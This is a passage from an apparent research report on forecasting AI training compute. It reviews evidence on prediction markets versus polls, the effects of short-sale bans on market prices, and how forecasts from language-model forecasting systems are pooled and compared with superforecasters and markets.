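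Choosing better forecasters may help less with compute than the table suggests. The project chose its superforecasters by their accuracy on more than 80 resolved questions a season, on the same subjects as the questions they later answered. Compute has far too few resolved questions for that, so organisers would have to choose people by their accuracy on other subjects. The 2022 tournament did this, and its superforecasters underestimated the cost of training runs by more than its experts did.

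### Sport, films and scientific replications

*Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared markets with polls and simple statistical models on topics that produce thousands of results. The study didn't randomly assign people to markets or polls, so the two groups may have differed in knowledge or interest.

Their main football model has only three inputs. It starts with a 58% chance that the home team wins, then adds half of the home team's winning rate minus the visitors', each measured over the team's last 16 games. If the home team has won 12 of those games and the visitors 8, the forecast is 0.58 + (0.75 − 0.50)/2, or about 71%.

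In predicting the final margin between the teams, the betting markets had a typical error of 13.3 points and this model 13.7, a difference of 3%. The average forecast in the online contest that Dani and colleagues also studied was off by 13.4 points, within 1% of the markets. A forecast based only on which team was playing at home would have been off by 14.5. Goel and colleagues cite a similar 2005 finding by Chen, Chu and co-authors that pooled expert opinions on football were about as accurate as markets.

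The film results are closer to forecasts of compute, because film revenue also varies by orders of magnitude. Goel and colleagues compared prices on the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money market, with a model based on the number of cinema screens and web searches for each film. For the opening-weekend revenue of 97 films, the typical error was 0.28 orders of magnitude for the market and 0.30 for the model, so the market's error was 6% smaller. Predicting the same average revenue for every film gave an error of 0.83.

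A simple model therefore captured almost all the information in the market's forecast, but it used data from the week before the film opened. Forecasters of a training run two years away have nothing equivalent to the number of screens. The closest substitute is the number of chips and data centres a company has on order.

Markets did slightly better than surveys in a matched comparison on scientific research. *Predicting replicability* (2021) combines four projects in which researchers forecast whether repeating a published study would give the same result. They first answered a survey and then traded for 10 to 14 days. Market prices were on the correct side of 50% for 75 of 103 studies, compared with 68 for the plain mean of the survey answers. The difference could easily be due to chance. The survey answers were also combined with a plain mean, the method that markets beat in the geopolitical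 experiments.

### When a price equals the average belief

People often read a price of 60 cents as the traders' average probability. *When do prediction markets return average beliefs?* (Mantovani and Filippin, 2026) sets out the conditions under which this is true and tests them in a laboratory. In theory, traders must keep their own beliefs instead of learning from the price, and have a particular attitude to risk.

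Suppose a trader has m dollars, gives the event a probability b, and faces a price p for a contract that pays $1. If doubling their money is worth the same to them however rich they are, which economists call logarithmic utility, they do best by buying

m(b − p) / (p(1 − p))

contracts, or selling that many if the number is negative. Purchases and sales have to match, so these amounts must add up to zero across all traders. If everyone has the same amount of money, this happens only when p equals the average of their beliefs.

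The five people from the earlier example gave probabilities of 50, 70, 80, 90 and 95% to a run of 10^27 FLOP. If they traded with equal money and logarithmic utility, the price would be 77 cents, the same as their mean. If the most confident person had five times as much money as each of the others, the price would rise to 85 cents. A market weights people by wealth, and in a long-running market wealth partly reflects past accuracy. This may be one reason prices beat a plain mean but not a pool that weights people directly.

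If the traders were indifferent to risk, each would bet everything on one side. At 70 cents, the three most optimistic people could buy 143 contracts each with $100, or 429 in total. The most pessimistic person could sell 333, and the person who believed the probability was exactly 70% would be willing to sell the rest, so the price would settle at 70 cents, below the mean of 77. Traders more cautious than those in the logarithmic case would settle on a price above the mean.

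Mantovani and Filippin gave participants private clues about which of two equally likely states was true, then let them trade a contract that paid out in one of the states. Some markets were continuous double auctions, in which people trade through an order book. Others were call auctions, which collect everyone's orders first and then carry them all out at a single price. The researchers also measured each participant's attitude to risk and put cautious and less cautious people in separate markets.

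Attitudes to risk made no significant difference to prices, but the type of auction did. Prices in the call auction stayed too close to 50%. This was unexpected, because traders in a call auction can't watch the price move, so they should mostly keep their own beliefs, and the price should be close to the average belief. Prices in the double auction ended up nearer to both the average belief and the true state, though only towards the end of trading.

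By the time the market closed, the traders' beliefs had moved towards the price. This did not make them better informed, and those with the strongest clues had often moved away from the truth. In a market on compute, an engineer with good information about a data centre might likewise come to doubt that information after seeing a price set by a few people who know less. An organiser who wants both trades and stated beliefs should therefore ask for beliefs before showing the price.

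### What carries over to compute

In the geopolitical experiments, polls did better than markets on questions that stayed open for a long time, as most questions about training runs do. RAND's question on a run of 10^27 FLOP stays open for about 20 months, far past the three-month point at which stated beliefs became more accurate than market prices. Few of the tournament's questions lasted 20 months, so the size of the polls' advantage at that length is unknown. Polls are probably still more accurate, since a thin market with a distant deadline gives people little reason to trade.

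Polls are at a disadvantage on compute because few questions have resolved, which leaves little basis for weighting forecasters by accuracy. Without such weights or extremizing, the pool of stated beliefs scored 0.249, which was worse than the market price. A compute poll could use weights based on the same people's forecasts on other subjects, but nobody knows how well those weights would transfer. A market depends less on past accuracy records, but it needs more traders than compute markets have attracted so far.

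Training compute differs most from the subjects of these experiments in its strong trend. Dana and colleagues used many questions about whether something dramatic would happen by a deadline, such as China seizing a disputed reef or Brazil becoming a permanent member of the UN Security Council. Expecting no change is usually right on such questions, and extremizing improves the score of a group that leans that way. Expecting no change in training compute would produce poor forecasts.

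Goel and colleagues' results suggest that a market or poll on compute should be judged by how much it improves on the trend line, the obvious simple model. A market that beat the trend line by only 3 to 6% would hardly be worth the cost, because the compute estimates used to score it are so uncertain.

### A randomised test on compute questions

A test could recruit 600 people, including some who work on chips or data centres, and randomly assign them to three arms of 200, with the specialists spread evenly. One arm would trade with an automated market maker, one would give probabilities individually, and one would give them in teams. Comparing the two polling arms would show how much teamwork affects accuracy. Traders would also give a probability before seeing each price, which would repeat the matched comparison without its main flaw. Every arm would offer the same prize money for accuracy.

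Each arm should contain four separate crowds of 50. One rich or persuasive trader can influence every price in a single market, and differences between the four crowds would show how much a result depends on who took part. Showing two of the crowds in each arm the trend line's forecast would also test whether people improve on the trend or, as in 2022, depart from it for reasons they find convincing.

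Questions about the largest training run alone would produce too few outcomes, so the experiment needs a broader set. It could include the training compute of particular companies' next models, the capacity of individual data centres, quarterly chip sales and monthly rental prices. Organisers should ask about each quantity 3, 12 and 24 months ahead and write the resolution rules in advance, including what happens if Epoch publishes no estimate.

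For questions about amounts, each crowd would forecast the chance of exceeding each of several thresholds, and the organisers would fit a curve through the answers. The score would be the squared error of this curve, added up across all possible thresholds on a logarithmic scale. If a forecaster names a single figure with certainty, this score equals the error in orders of magnitude. The organisers should compare scores at fixed dates before resolution, because an average over the whole time a question is open would hide any change in which method is more accurate. They should choose the pooling formula before the first question resolves.

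The number of questions needed depends on how much luck remains in the comparison. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) explains that a forecaster's expected score is the sum of two parts. For a yes-or-no question with true probability p and forecast q, the expected squared error is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part is the same for everyone who answers the question, so it cancels when we subtract one method's expected score from another's. Actual score gaps still vary with the outcomes. If d is the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps across questions, a test needs about 7.85/d² independent questions for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

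The table applies this formula to gaps of the size found in the Good Judgment Project. Its last column assumes that questions come in groups of five about the same company or data centre, and that score gaps within a group have a correlation of 0.3. This multiplies the number of questions needed by 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2.

| Gap to be detected | d | Independent questions needed | Questions needed in groups of five |
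|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted pool of beliefs against market price | 0.14 | 430 | 940 |
| Market maker against order book | 0.19 | 220 | 490 |
| Price averaged with beliefs against price alone | 0.27 | 100 | 230 |

Even these numbers are optimistic, because they are calculated as if the groups were independent. One event, such as a collapse in AI investment, could affect almost every compute question at once. Elections have the same problem. In a comparison of forecasts of the 2024 US races, *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that the markets broadly agreed and that models based on opinion polls were the outliers. But Donald Trump won all seven closely fought states, so any method that leaned slightly more towards him looked better in all of them, which makes the seven results closer to one test than to seven.

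If the score gaps on any two compute questions had a correlation of 0.05, 200 questions would be only as informative as 18 independent ones, and no number of questions could be as informative as more than 20. With 18, the smallest gap the test could reliably detect would be about five times the gap between the adjusted pool and the market price. The test could therefore identify a method that fails badly, but it probably couldn't show whether a good market was better than a good poll. Adding questions about the same year would barely help, so the organisers would do better to repeat a smaller test over several years and include questions from other fast-growing industries, such as batteries and solar power.

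## Experiments on restricting short sales

In most of the markets described so far, traders could bet in either direction. Some exchanges and experimenters have banned short sales, in which a trader sells a contract they do not own and profits if its value falls. Under a ban, traders who think a price is too high can sell only contracts they already hold, while those who think it is too low can keep buying.

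### Miller's argument

The economist Edward Miller argued in 1977 that this asymmetry makes prices too high. Suppose five traders value a contract on a 10^27 FLOP run at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 cents. There are 150 contracts, and each trader can afford to hold 100. Above 40 cents, only the most optimistic trader wants to buy, which leaves 50 contracts unsold. At 40 cents, the next most optimistic trader will buy those, so the price settles there. This is above the average valuation of 30 cents because the three least optimistic traders have no effect on the price. Bart and Masse (1981), in *Divergence of Opinion and Risk*, likewise summarise Miller as claiming that the price reflects only the most optimistic minority.

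Scheinkman and Xiong (2004), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs, Speculation and Trading in Financial Markets*, turn the argument into a model. Traders' beliefs range evenly from κ below the average to κ above it. Because traders dislike risk, the price without a ban is lower than the average belief by some amount A, which grows with the number of contracts and the uncertainty about what they will pay. Subtracting the price without a ban from the price with one gives the overpricing:

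(√κ − √A)²

This holds when κ is larger than A. When κ is smaller, even the most pessimistic trader wants to own some contracts, so the ban changes nothing. If A is 5 cents, widening κ from 10 to 20 cents raises the overpricing from 0.9 to 5 cents. Two predictions follow from Miller's argument: a ban raises prices, and it raises them more when people disagree more.

A price can even exceed the payout that the most optimistic trader expects. Scheinkman and Xiong describe a 1978 model by Harrison and Kreps in which people buy in order to resell. Suppose two groups both put the chance of a 10^27 run at 50%, and both think next month's report on chip deliveries is equally likely to be good or bad. The first group would move to 80% after a good report and 20% after a bad one. The second group would ignore the report and stay at 50%. An owner could sell to the first group for 80 cents after a good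 report, or to the second for 50 cents after a bad one. Both groups would therefore pay up to 65 cents today, the average of those two prices, although neither thinks the run is more than 50% likely.

### The reply from Diamond and Verrecchia

Diamond and Verrecchia (1987), in *Constraints on Short-Selling and Asset Price Adjustment to Private Information*, object that traders who know about a ban will allow for the missing sellers. They compare the ban to a referendum in which people can vote yes or abstain. Deciding by a majority of votes cast would favour yes, but requiring a fixed number of yes votes can remove the bias. Traders can make a similar correction by treating a quiet market as a sign that some people wanted to sell and couldn't.

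Their model suits a prediction market well, because the asset ends up worth either 0 or 1, with equal chances. A market maker sets prices to break even on each trade. In the numerical example, a potential trader turns up with 50% probability at each moment. Half the traders know the outcome, and half already own the asset. Those who don't know the outcome buy or sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. The table shows the first step, starting from a price of 50 cents.

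| Event | Chance without a ban | Chance with a ban | New value without a ban | New value with a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone buys | 25% | 25% | 75 cents | 75 cents |
| Someone sells | 25% | 12.5% | 25 cents | 25 cents |
| Nobody trades | 50% | 62.5% | 50 cents | 45 cents |

The average new value is 50 cents in both cases, so the ban creates no upward bias. But the ban prevents some sales, and the absence of a trade is much weaker evidence than a sale. Prices therefore take longer to reflect what informed traders know, especially when the news is bad. In a market on a training run, bad news would be evidence that the run won't happen.

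The last traded price can still be misleading. After a period without trades under the ban, it remains at 50 cents when the asset is worth 45. Anyone who treats old prices from a five-trader market as forecasts would make this mistake repeatedly.

A restriction that falls short of a ban can have the opposite effect. If short sellers have to wait for their money, people who need cash stop selling short while informed traders continue, so each short sale becomes stronger evidence. Prediction markets similarly hold a trader's stake until the contract settles. However, the model assumes an interest rate of zero, and over two years the lost interest would discourage informed traders too.

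### A share worth 125, 375 or 525

In *The Effect of Short-Selling on the Aggregation of Information*, Veiga and Vorsatz (2008) tested in the laboratory whether real people allow for missing sellers. In 12 sessions of 12 traders, 144 students at Maastricht University traded a share that was equally likely to be worth 125, 375 or 525 units of experimental money. Veiga and Vorsatz took this design from a 1988 experiment by Plott and Sunder.

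At the start of each five-minute round, every student received four shares and a large loan. From the second of the ten rounds on, six of the 12 students also received a clue. If the share was worth 525, for example, three of them learned that it was not worth 125 and the other three learned that it was not worth 375. Together the six had enough information to work out the value, but none had enough alone. Six sessions banned short sales, and the other six let each student sell up to ten shares they did not own.

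| True value | Average closing price, short sales banned | Average closing price, short sales allowed | Error, banned | Error, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 346 | 283 | 221 (too high) | 158 (too high) |
| 375 | 384 | 381 | 9 (too high) | 6 (too high) |
| 525 | 423 | 389 | 102 (too low) | 136 (too low) |

Allowing short sales lowered the price both when the share was overvalued, which made the market more accurate, and when it was undervalued, which made the market less accurate. The small change at 375 could be due to chance.

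On balance, prices were more accurate when short sales were allowed. Across the three values, the average closing price was 384 with the ban and 351 without it, while the share was worth 342 on average, so most of the bias disappeared. The gap between the prices of the highest-value and lowest-value shares also grew from 77 to 106, which made the price a better guide to the true value, though still a poor one because the true values differed by 400.

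The price of the share worth 525 probably fell because of traders who knew only that it was not worth 375. They knew it was worth either 125 or 525, an average of 325, so selling short at about 390 looked sensible. To see their mistake, they would have had to infer the other group's clue from the price. When the share was worth 525, these traders earned 1,526 units a round with short sales allowed and 2,089 under the ban.

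Practice helped more when short sales were allowed. In Veiga and Vorsatz's statistical model, the closing price of the 125 share fell from 332 on its first appearance to 235 on its third, but only from 367 to 338 when short sales were banned. Traders in compute markets rarely get to practice on the same kind of question repeatedly within an hour and a half.

Students without clues lost more when others could sell short. Their average earnings fell from 1,322 to 1,167 units a round, and they could have had 1,367 by not trading. On a public platform, losses like these might drive uninformed people away and further reduce trading in a thin market.

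Veiga and Vorsatz ran the sessions with the ban in June 2007 and the others in April 2008, which weakens the comparison. The two groups of students may have differed, and they saw the three values in different orders.

### Five percentage points in Bonn

In *Short Sale Constraints, Divergence of Opinion and Asset Value*, Fellner and Theissen (2011) had each group trade for ten periods with a ban on short sales and ten without, and half of the groups started with the ban. The experiment had 18 sessions at the University of Bonn with ten students each, and four of the sessions used people who had taken part before. The share was equally likely to be worth 100 or 200. In most sessions, every student received a clue about the value and knew how often such clues were right, which was 60% of the time in some sessions and 80% in others. Two sessions had no clues.

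The ban raised the average price by about 5 units, or 3.3% of the share's expected value of 150. Subtracting 100 from the price gives the percentage chance that the share is worth 200, so the effect corresponds to about 5 percentage points in a prediction market.

Miller's second prediction failed. The ban did not raise prices more with 80% clues than with 60% clues, although the variance of beliefs was six times as large. It also raised prices by about 5 units when there were no clues and so no differences in information. That increase doesn't fit Diamond and Verrecchia's theory either, since it predicts no average effect. Fellner and Theissen suggest that disagreement mattered little because their students knew exactly how reliable the clues were, whereas investors often overrate their own information. Forecasters of training runs aren't told how reliable their information is, so they are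 probably more like investors in this respect.

The table converts the average prices into probabilities and compares them with the answer someone would give after seeing all ten clues.

| Accuracy of clues | True value | Probability from all the clues | Market, short sales allowed | Market, short sales banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 69% | 52% | 53% |
| 60% | 100 | 31% | 41% | 52% |
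| 80% | 200 | Almost 100% | 77% | 79% |
| 80% | 100 | Almost 0% | 27% | 34% |

Most of the ban's effect came when the share was worth 100, as Diamond and Verrecchia's point about bad news would suggest. With 60% clues and a ban, the market's probability was almost the same whatever the share was worth, so its price contained no useful information. Of the four differences between the last two columns, only the one for a share worth 100 with 60% clues is statistically significant, and the test somewhat overstates that significance because it treats periods with the same ten people as independent.

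The ban also reduced trading from an average of 18.7 to 12.2 trades per period. Short sales made up 31% of all sales when Fellner and Theissen allowed them. The gap between the best offers to buy and sell tended to widen under the ban, which makes a price harder to read as a forecast. Students who had taken part before produced much the same overpricing as newcomers.

### Bubbles, borrowing and two shares at once

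Several other experiments use a share that pays dividends over many periods and whose value everyone can calculate. Prices in these markets often rise far above that value and then crash. In *The Effect of Short Selling on Bubbles and Crashes*, Haruvy and Noussair (2006) found that relaxing limits on short sales lowered prices but did not make them follow the share's true value. According to Fellner and Theissen's review, prices could fall well below it. Haruvy and Noussair argue that prices in these markets depend on how much traders can sell short and how much cash they have to buy shares.

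Results from similar experiments vary. King and co-authors (1993) found that allowing short sales had little effect on bubbles. Ackert, Charupat and colleagues (2002), in *Bubbles in Experimental Asset Markets*, found smaller booms and crashes when traders could sell short and had to buy with their own money. Bhojraj and co-authors (2009) found that relaxing the limits on short selling could make overpricing worse when a computer program kept buying and pushed the price up.

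Large chance variation between these markets may be one reason for the disagreement. In *The effect of short selling and borrowing on market prices*, Duchêne, Guerci and colleagues (2019) compared markets that allowed only borrowing to buy shares, only short sales, both or neither. Neither borrowing nor short selling had a significant effect on prices or on traders' own price forecasts, because markets under the same rules differed so widely. An earlier version of the paper reports that borrowing tended to increase overvaluation and short selling to reduce it, in line with Miller. The study is weak evidence against an effect, because it would probably have missed one of the size found in Bonn.

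Hauser and Huber (2012), in *Short-selling constraints as cause for price distortions*, let people trade two shares, one with a much larger total value than the other. When they restricted borrowing or short sales, the smaller share traded above its true value and the larger one below. Lifting the restrictions brought both prices closer to their true values. A restriction can therefore distort relative prices as well as the overall price level, which matters for a market that divides possible training runs into several contracts.

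Fellner and Theissen also describe a field experiment by Kaplan and co-authors (2010) on the stock market. A large asset manager randomly withheld some of its shares from investors who borrow shares to sell them short. This had no significant effect on prices, perhaps because those investors could borrow the same shares elsewhere. Studies of the American ban on shorting financial stocks in September 2008 have reached different conclusions about its effect, and the government announced its bank rescue on the same day as the ban.

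### "No" contracts as short sales

Most prediction markets offer both "yes" and "no" contracts, so a ban on short sales doesn't stop pessimists from betting against an event. Suppose "yes" on a 10^27 FLOP run trades at 58 cents and "no" at 42. Someone who sells "yes" short receives 58 cents and pays out a dollar if the run happens, so they gain 58 cents if it doesn't happen and lose 42 if it does. Someone who buys "no" for 42 cents has the same gain and loss.

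Miller's argument also relies on a fixed supply, like that of a company's shares, but most prediction contracts can be created on demand. An exchange can issue a new pair whenever one person will pay 58 cents for "yes" and another will pay 42 cents for "no", so the supply grows as optimists buy more, as long as pessimists take the other side.

A ban on short sales matters when the organiser issues contracts on only one side. In the laboratory markets, the experimenters handed out shares, and traders had no opposite share to buy. A compute market would be similar if its only contract paid, say, one cent for every 0.01 orders of magnitude by which the largest run exceeded 10^27 FLOP. Traders who thought the contract overpriced could sell their initial holding but would then have no further way to bet against it.

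Brahma, Das and co-authors ran the closest test in a prediction market, comparing automated market makers in experiments with human traders. Some sessions barred short positions, but those sessions also gave traders different amounts of money and contracts to start with, so the results don't show which change affected prices or how large an effect barring short positions would have on its own.

Contracts on related thresholds also need a "no" side. Manifold prices implied that a Chinese run above 10^26 FLOP was more likely than one above 10^25. Without "no" contracts or short sales, nobody could have made money by correcting those prices.

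### Ranges of FLOP whose prices add up to more than 1

A ban on short sales is most likely to cause trouble when a market divides a quantity into ranges and offers one contract for each. Suppose three traders forecast the size of the largest training run known by the end of 2027. The first expects a slowdown, the second expects a milder slowdown, and the third expects the trend to continue.

| Largest run (FLOP) | First trader | Second trader | Third trader | Average | Highest |
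|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2×10^27 | 50% | 15% | 5% | 23% | 50% |
| 2×10^27 to 5×10^27 | 30% | 50% | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| 5×10^27 to 10^28 | 15% | 25% | 45% | 28% | 45% |
| Above 10^28 | 5% | 10% | 30% | 15% | 30% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 175% |

If the organiser issues only a few contracts on each range and nobody can sell short, the trader who values each range most buys its contracts. The four prices could then reach 50, 50, 45 and 30 cents, a total of $1.75 for a set of contracts that will pay exactly $1. Every trader thinks most of the prices are too high but can respond only by not buying.

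With short sales, anyone could sell one contract on each range, collect $1.75, pay out $1 and keep 75 cents. Buying a "no" contract on each of the four ranges would give the same profit, because the contracts would cost $2.25 in total and three of them would pay out $1 each. Trades like these would continue until the prices added up to about a dollar.

A trader who thinks one range is too expensive can also buy all the others. This is equivalent to a short sale when the prices add up to $1. But at the prices above, a trader betting against a run over 10^28 FLOP would have to pay $1.45 for the other three contracts, which together would return at most $1.

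Dividing each price by the total corrects the total but does not recover the opinions that the ban kept out of the prices. The resulting forecast is 29, 29, 26 and 17%, which makes the two lowest ranges look equally likely, although the traders' average belief is ten points higher for the second. Using fewer ranges reduces the problem. If the organiser merged the two lowest, the first trader would pay 80 cents for the combined contract and the total would fall from $1.75 to $1.55.

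The price of the most extreme range may be the most distorted. Ackert and colleagues studied one share that, like a lottery ticket, had a small chance of a large payout. When bubbles formed, people overpaid for it even more than for the ordinary share. A contract on a training run far above the trend has the same appeal, and if short sales are banned, people who think it is overpriced can't push its price down.

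Organisers can avoid these problems without allowing short sales. They can sell complete sets, with one contract on each range, for $1. A trader can then buy a set and sell the overpriced contracts separately, which has the same effect as shorting them. Hanson's logarithmic market maker also solves them, because its formula makes the prices of all the ranges add up to 1 after every trade.

### Testing a ban on compute questions

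Nobody has published an experiment that restricts short sales in a market on AI or compute. Such an experiment could be fairly quick, because it would not have to wait for a training run to finish. At the start, researchers could give some groups only contracts that pay if a 10^27 run happens by a given date, and give other groups only contracts that pay if it doesn't. They would ban short sales in all the groups. If the ban has no effect, prices in the two kinds of market should imply the same probability that the run happens by that date.

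If the ban raised the price of either contract by 5 points, as in Bonn, the implied probabilities would differ by 10 points. If prices in identical markets typically scatter by 10 points, researchers would need about 16 markets of each kind, or 320 people in groups of ten, for an 80% chance of a significant result. If prices scatter by 20 points, they would need about 63 markets of each kind. The wide variation that Duchêne and colleagues found suggests planning for the larger number.

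### A crowd that forecasts compute too low

Forecasters in 2022 mostly underestimated compute, so a rule that gives optimists more influence might have improved their forecasts. In the earlier example, five people put the chance of a 10^26 run by the end of 2025 at 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40%. Their mean of 23% had a Brier score of 0.59. If a ban on short sales moved the price to the second-highest belief, 30%, as in the example of Miller's argument, the score would improve to 0.49.

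The improvement depends entirely on how the organiser words the contract. If the contract pays when there is no such run, the same people value it at 90, 85, 80, 70 and 60 cents. The ban moves the price to 85 cents, which implies a 15% chance of a run and gives a worse score of 0.72. A ban adds no information about training runs, so it improves the forecast only when its bias happens to run in the opposite direction to the crowd's.

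The effect would probably be smaller in real markets than in this example. An increase of 5 points, as in Bonn, would raise the mean from 23 to 28% and improve the score only to 0.52. In a market on an amount of compute, the price usually won't rise above the highest forecast. In the earlier example of five FLOP forecasts that were all too low, moving from the median to the second-highest forecast reduces the error only from 1.2 to 0.9 orders of magnitude. Traders hoping to resell at a profit could push the price higher, but for reasons that have little to do with the size of the run.

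Forecasters have since made the opposite error, overestimating growth in compute. Manifold's traders gave a 57% chance to a Chinese run above 10^26 FLOP before 2026, and it did not happen. A ban on short sales that raised that probability by 5 percentage points would have worsened the Brier score from 0.32 to 0.38. The trend line also overestimated the record for September 2026, even though Josh You had already estimated how many GPUs a 10^27 FLOP run would need. That estimate was bad news for anyone holding a contract on an early 10^27 run, and Diamond and Verrecchia expect a ban to delay the response of prices to bad news most.

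## AI forecasters and how their outputs are pooled

Markets and polls on compute have struggled partly because few people spend time on them. A forecasting system built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can research a question in minutes for a few dollars. On questions that resolve within a few months, the best of these systems are now about as accurate as superforecasters. They still need an aggregation rule, because a model often gives different answers when asked the same question twice.

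### From a question to a probability

The investment firm Bridgewater describes its forecasting system in detail in *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025). The system runs ten copies of a language model on the same question. Each copy searches the news, uses what it finds to choose its next search, and ends with a probability and its reasoning. Another copy, the supervisor, compares the ten answers and runs more searches to settle disagreements. A formula then moves the resulting probability further from 50%.

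For example, one copy answering RAND's question about a 10^27 FLOP run might read that GPT-6 Astra used "nearly 10^27" and treat the threshold as passed. The supervisor could catch the mistake by looking up Epoch's estimate and RAND's rules.

Searching helps the system most on questions about recent events. On 64 market questions that closed in August 2025, its Brier score was 0.100 with search. Without search it was 0.361, which is worse than the score from always answering 50%.

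Alur and colleagues compared several ways of combining the ten answers to each of 498 questions from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasters. They scored the combined answers before applying the final formula.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One of the ten answers, chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| Mean | 0.1140 |
| Median | 0.1138 |
| A model picks the best answer | 0.1191 |
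| A model reads all ten and gives its own forecast | 0.1168 |
| A supervisor that can search again | 0.1125 |

Asking a model to judge the forecasts worked worse than averaging them, because the model gave too much weight to unusual answers. The supervisor did better because it could look for new evidence, and it replaced the mean only when it was highly confident in its correction.

### Platt scaling

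The final formula is called Platt scaling. It turns a forecast p into

p′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(aL + c))), where L = ln(p / (1 − p))

Platt scaling changes a forecast's log-odds, L, to aL + c. The number a stretches or shrinks the log-odds, and c shifts them all by the same amount. Analysts usually choose a and c by fitting the formula to past forecasts and their outcomes. When c is zero, Platt scaling is the same as extremizing with a power of a.

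Alur and colleagues set c to zero and a to √3, or about 1.73, which changes a 70% forecast to 81% and a 20% forecast to 8%. They found that language models hedge too much, possibly because of how developers train them on human ratings. One model, for example, put the chance that a swimming record would survive another month at 98%, then cut it to 97% to allow for unknown risks.

The value √3 comes from Neyman and Roughgarden's work on averaging experts' estimates. Their result concerns distances from a starting estimate, not log-odds, so it doesn't prove that √3 is right here. Using √3 still improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Fitting the formula to the ForecastBench questions themselves gave 0.1071, and fitting it to a different set of questions gave 0.1104. Settings learned on other subjects may therefore work less well on compute.

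The gain from the supervisor is less certain. Alur and colleagues report the same score, 0.1076, for the plain mean after Platt scaling and for the complete system. If both figures are right, the supervisor did not improve the score of the recalibrated forecasts.

Like other extremizing methods, Platt scaling with c at zero makes a forecast worse when it is on the wrong side of 50%. A positive c can correct forecasts that are too low, as long as later forecasts are too low as well. For instance, setting a to 1 and c to ln 4 would raise a 20% forecast to 50%.

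### Scores against superforecasters and market prices

The table gives the complete system's Brier scores on three sets of questions. The last column covers 322 questions from busy prediction markets, each asked on five dates.

| | ForecastBench, 498 questions | ForecastBench market questions, 76 | Busy markets, 1,610 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 0.108 | 0.075 | 0.126 |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.111 | 0.074 | |
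| Market price | | 0.097 | 0.111 |
| OpenAI's o3 model alone | 0.122 | 0.110 | 0.132 |

The differences between the AIA Forecaster and the superforecasters could easily be due to chance. The market's lead in the last column is stronger evidence of a real difference, though it narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance.

The system scored 0.075 on the 76 market questions when it had access to the market price and 0.085 when it did not. Both scores were better than that of the market price alone.

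Most of these questions had already resolved when the system answered them, so its searches could have revealed the outcomes. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of search results contained information from after the date of the forecast. When they replaced the system's forecast with 50% on every question with at least five suspicious results, the score worsened by less than 1%. The leaks often came from regularly updated web pages, because a search for an old version returns the current one. Past questions on training compute would be especially vulnerable, because Epoch keeps adding to and revising its data.

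### Adding an AI forecast to a market price

On the busy markets, a weighted average of the price and the AI forecast beat either alone. The best weights were 67% for the price and 33% for the AI, and the combination scored 0.106, compared with 0.111 for the price and 0.126 for the AI. Alur and colleagues tested each forecast using weights fitted to the others.

A less accurate forecast can improve a more accurate one if the two disagree enough. If the price has weight w, the combined Brier score is

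wM + (1 − w)A − w(1 − w)D

where M is the price's score, A is the AI's score, and D is the average squared difference between the two forecasts. The published figures imply a D of about 0.04, so the AI and the market typically differed by around 20 percentage points. With that much disagreement, a simple half-and-half average would have scored about 0.107, so the exact weights mattered little.

Averaging the AI's forecast with the market price did not help on the 76 ForecastBench market questions. The average scored 0.079 and the AI alone scored 0.075 (lower is better). This is weak evidence against combining, because the AI had probably already used the market price in its forecast.

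An AI forecast that stays close to the market price adds little to it. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that one of the top 30 entries on ForecastBench was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of questions. The match doesn't prove that the system copied the price, but D would be close to zero on those questions either way. Anyone averaging an AI forecast with a market on compute should therefore keep the AI from seeing the price during its research.

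Combining an AI forecast with a market price may help less as AI systems do more of the trading, because a price set by AI traders would probably share many of the AI forecaster's mistakes. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a founder of the forecasting company Preseen predicts that AI systems will soon dominate Kalshi and Polymarket.

### Results in 2026

In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters still outperformed every model on ForecastBench. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* no longer found a significant difference between superforecasters and the best systems, from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Half the benchmark's questions come from data series such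 as share prices, and half from forecasting platforms and markets. On the questions from platforms and markets, Cassi's system was the first AI to score above the superforecasters' median.

The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and newer AI systems answered different questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to adjust for the difference in questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving machines with human performance as it was in 2024. The institute accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

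Matching superforecasters on this test also doesn't mean beating a market. Dominus compared 527 sets of forecasts with market prices and found that 442 were significantly worse, and that none was significantly better after correcting for multiple tests. The comparison slightly favored the market, because it used prices from ten days after the ones the forecasters had seen.

AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended on 5 September, according to the Hindustan Times. No AI had previously won the cup, a seasonal contest for people and bots. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* had reported that Metaculus users gave a bot a 15% chance of winning it. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his system. A cup has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects the order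 of the leaders.

Metaculus runs a better-controlled comparison, FutureEval, between a team of ten Pro Forecasters and a team of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on other questions. The score is about 100 times the difference between the two teams' logarithmic scores, and a negative score means the Pros were more accurate. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.3 in spring 2026 and −0.3 in summer 2026. On a yes-or-no question, −20 means the bots gave the correct answer about 18% less probability than the Pros did, while −0.3 is almost a tie. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot in summer 2026.

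### What separated strong bots from weak ones

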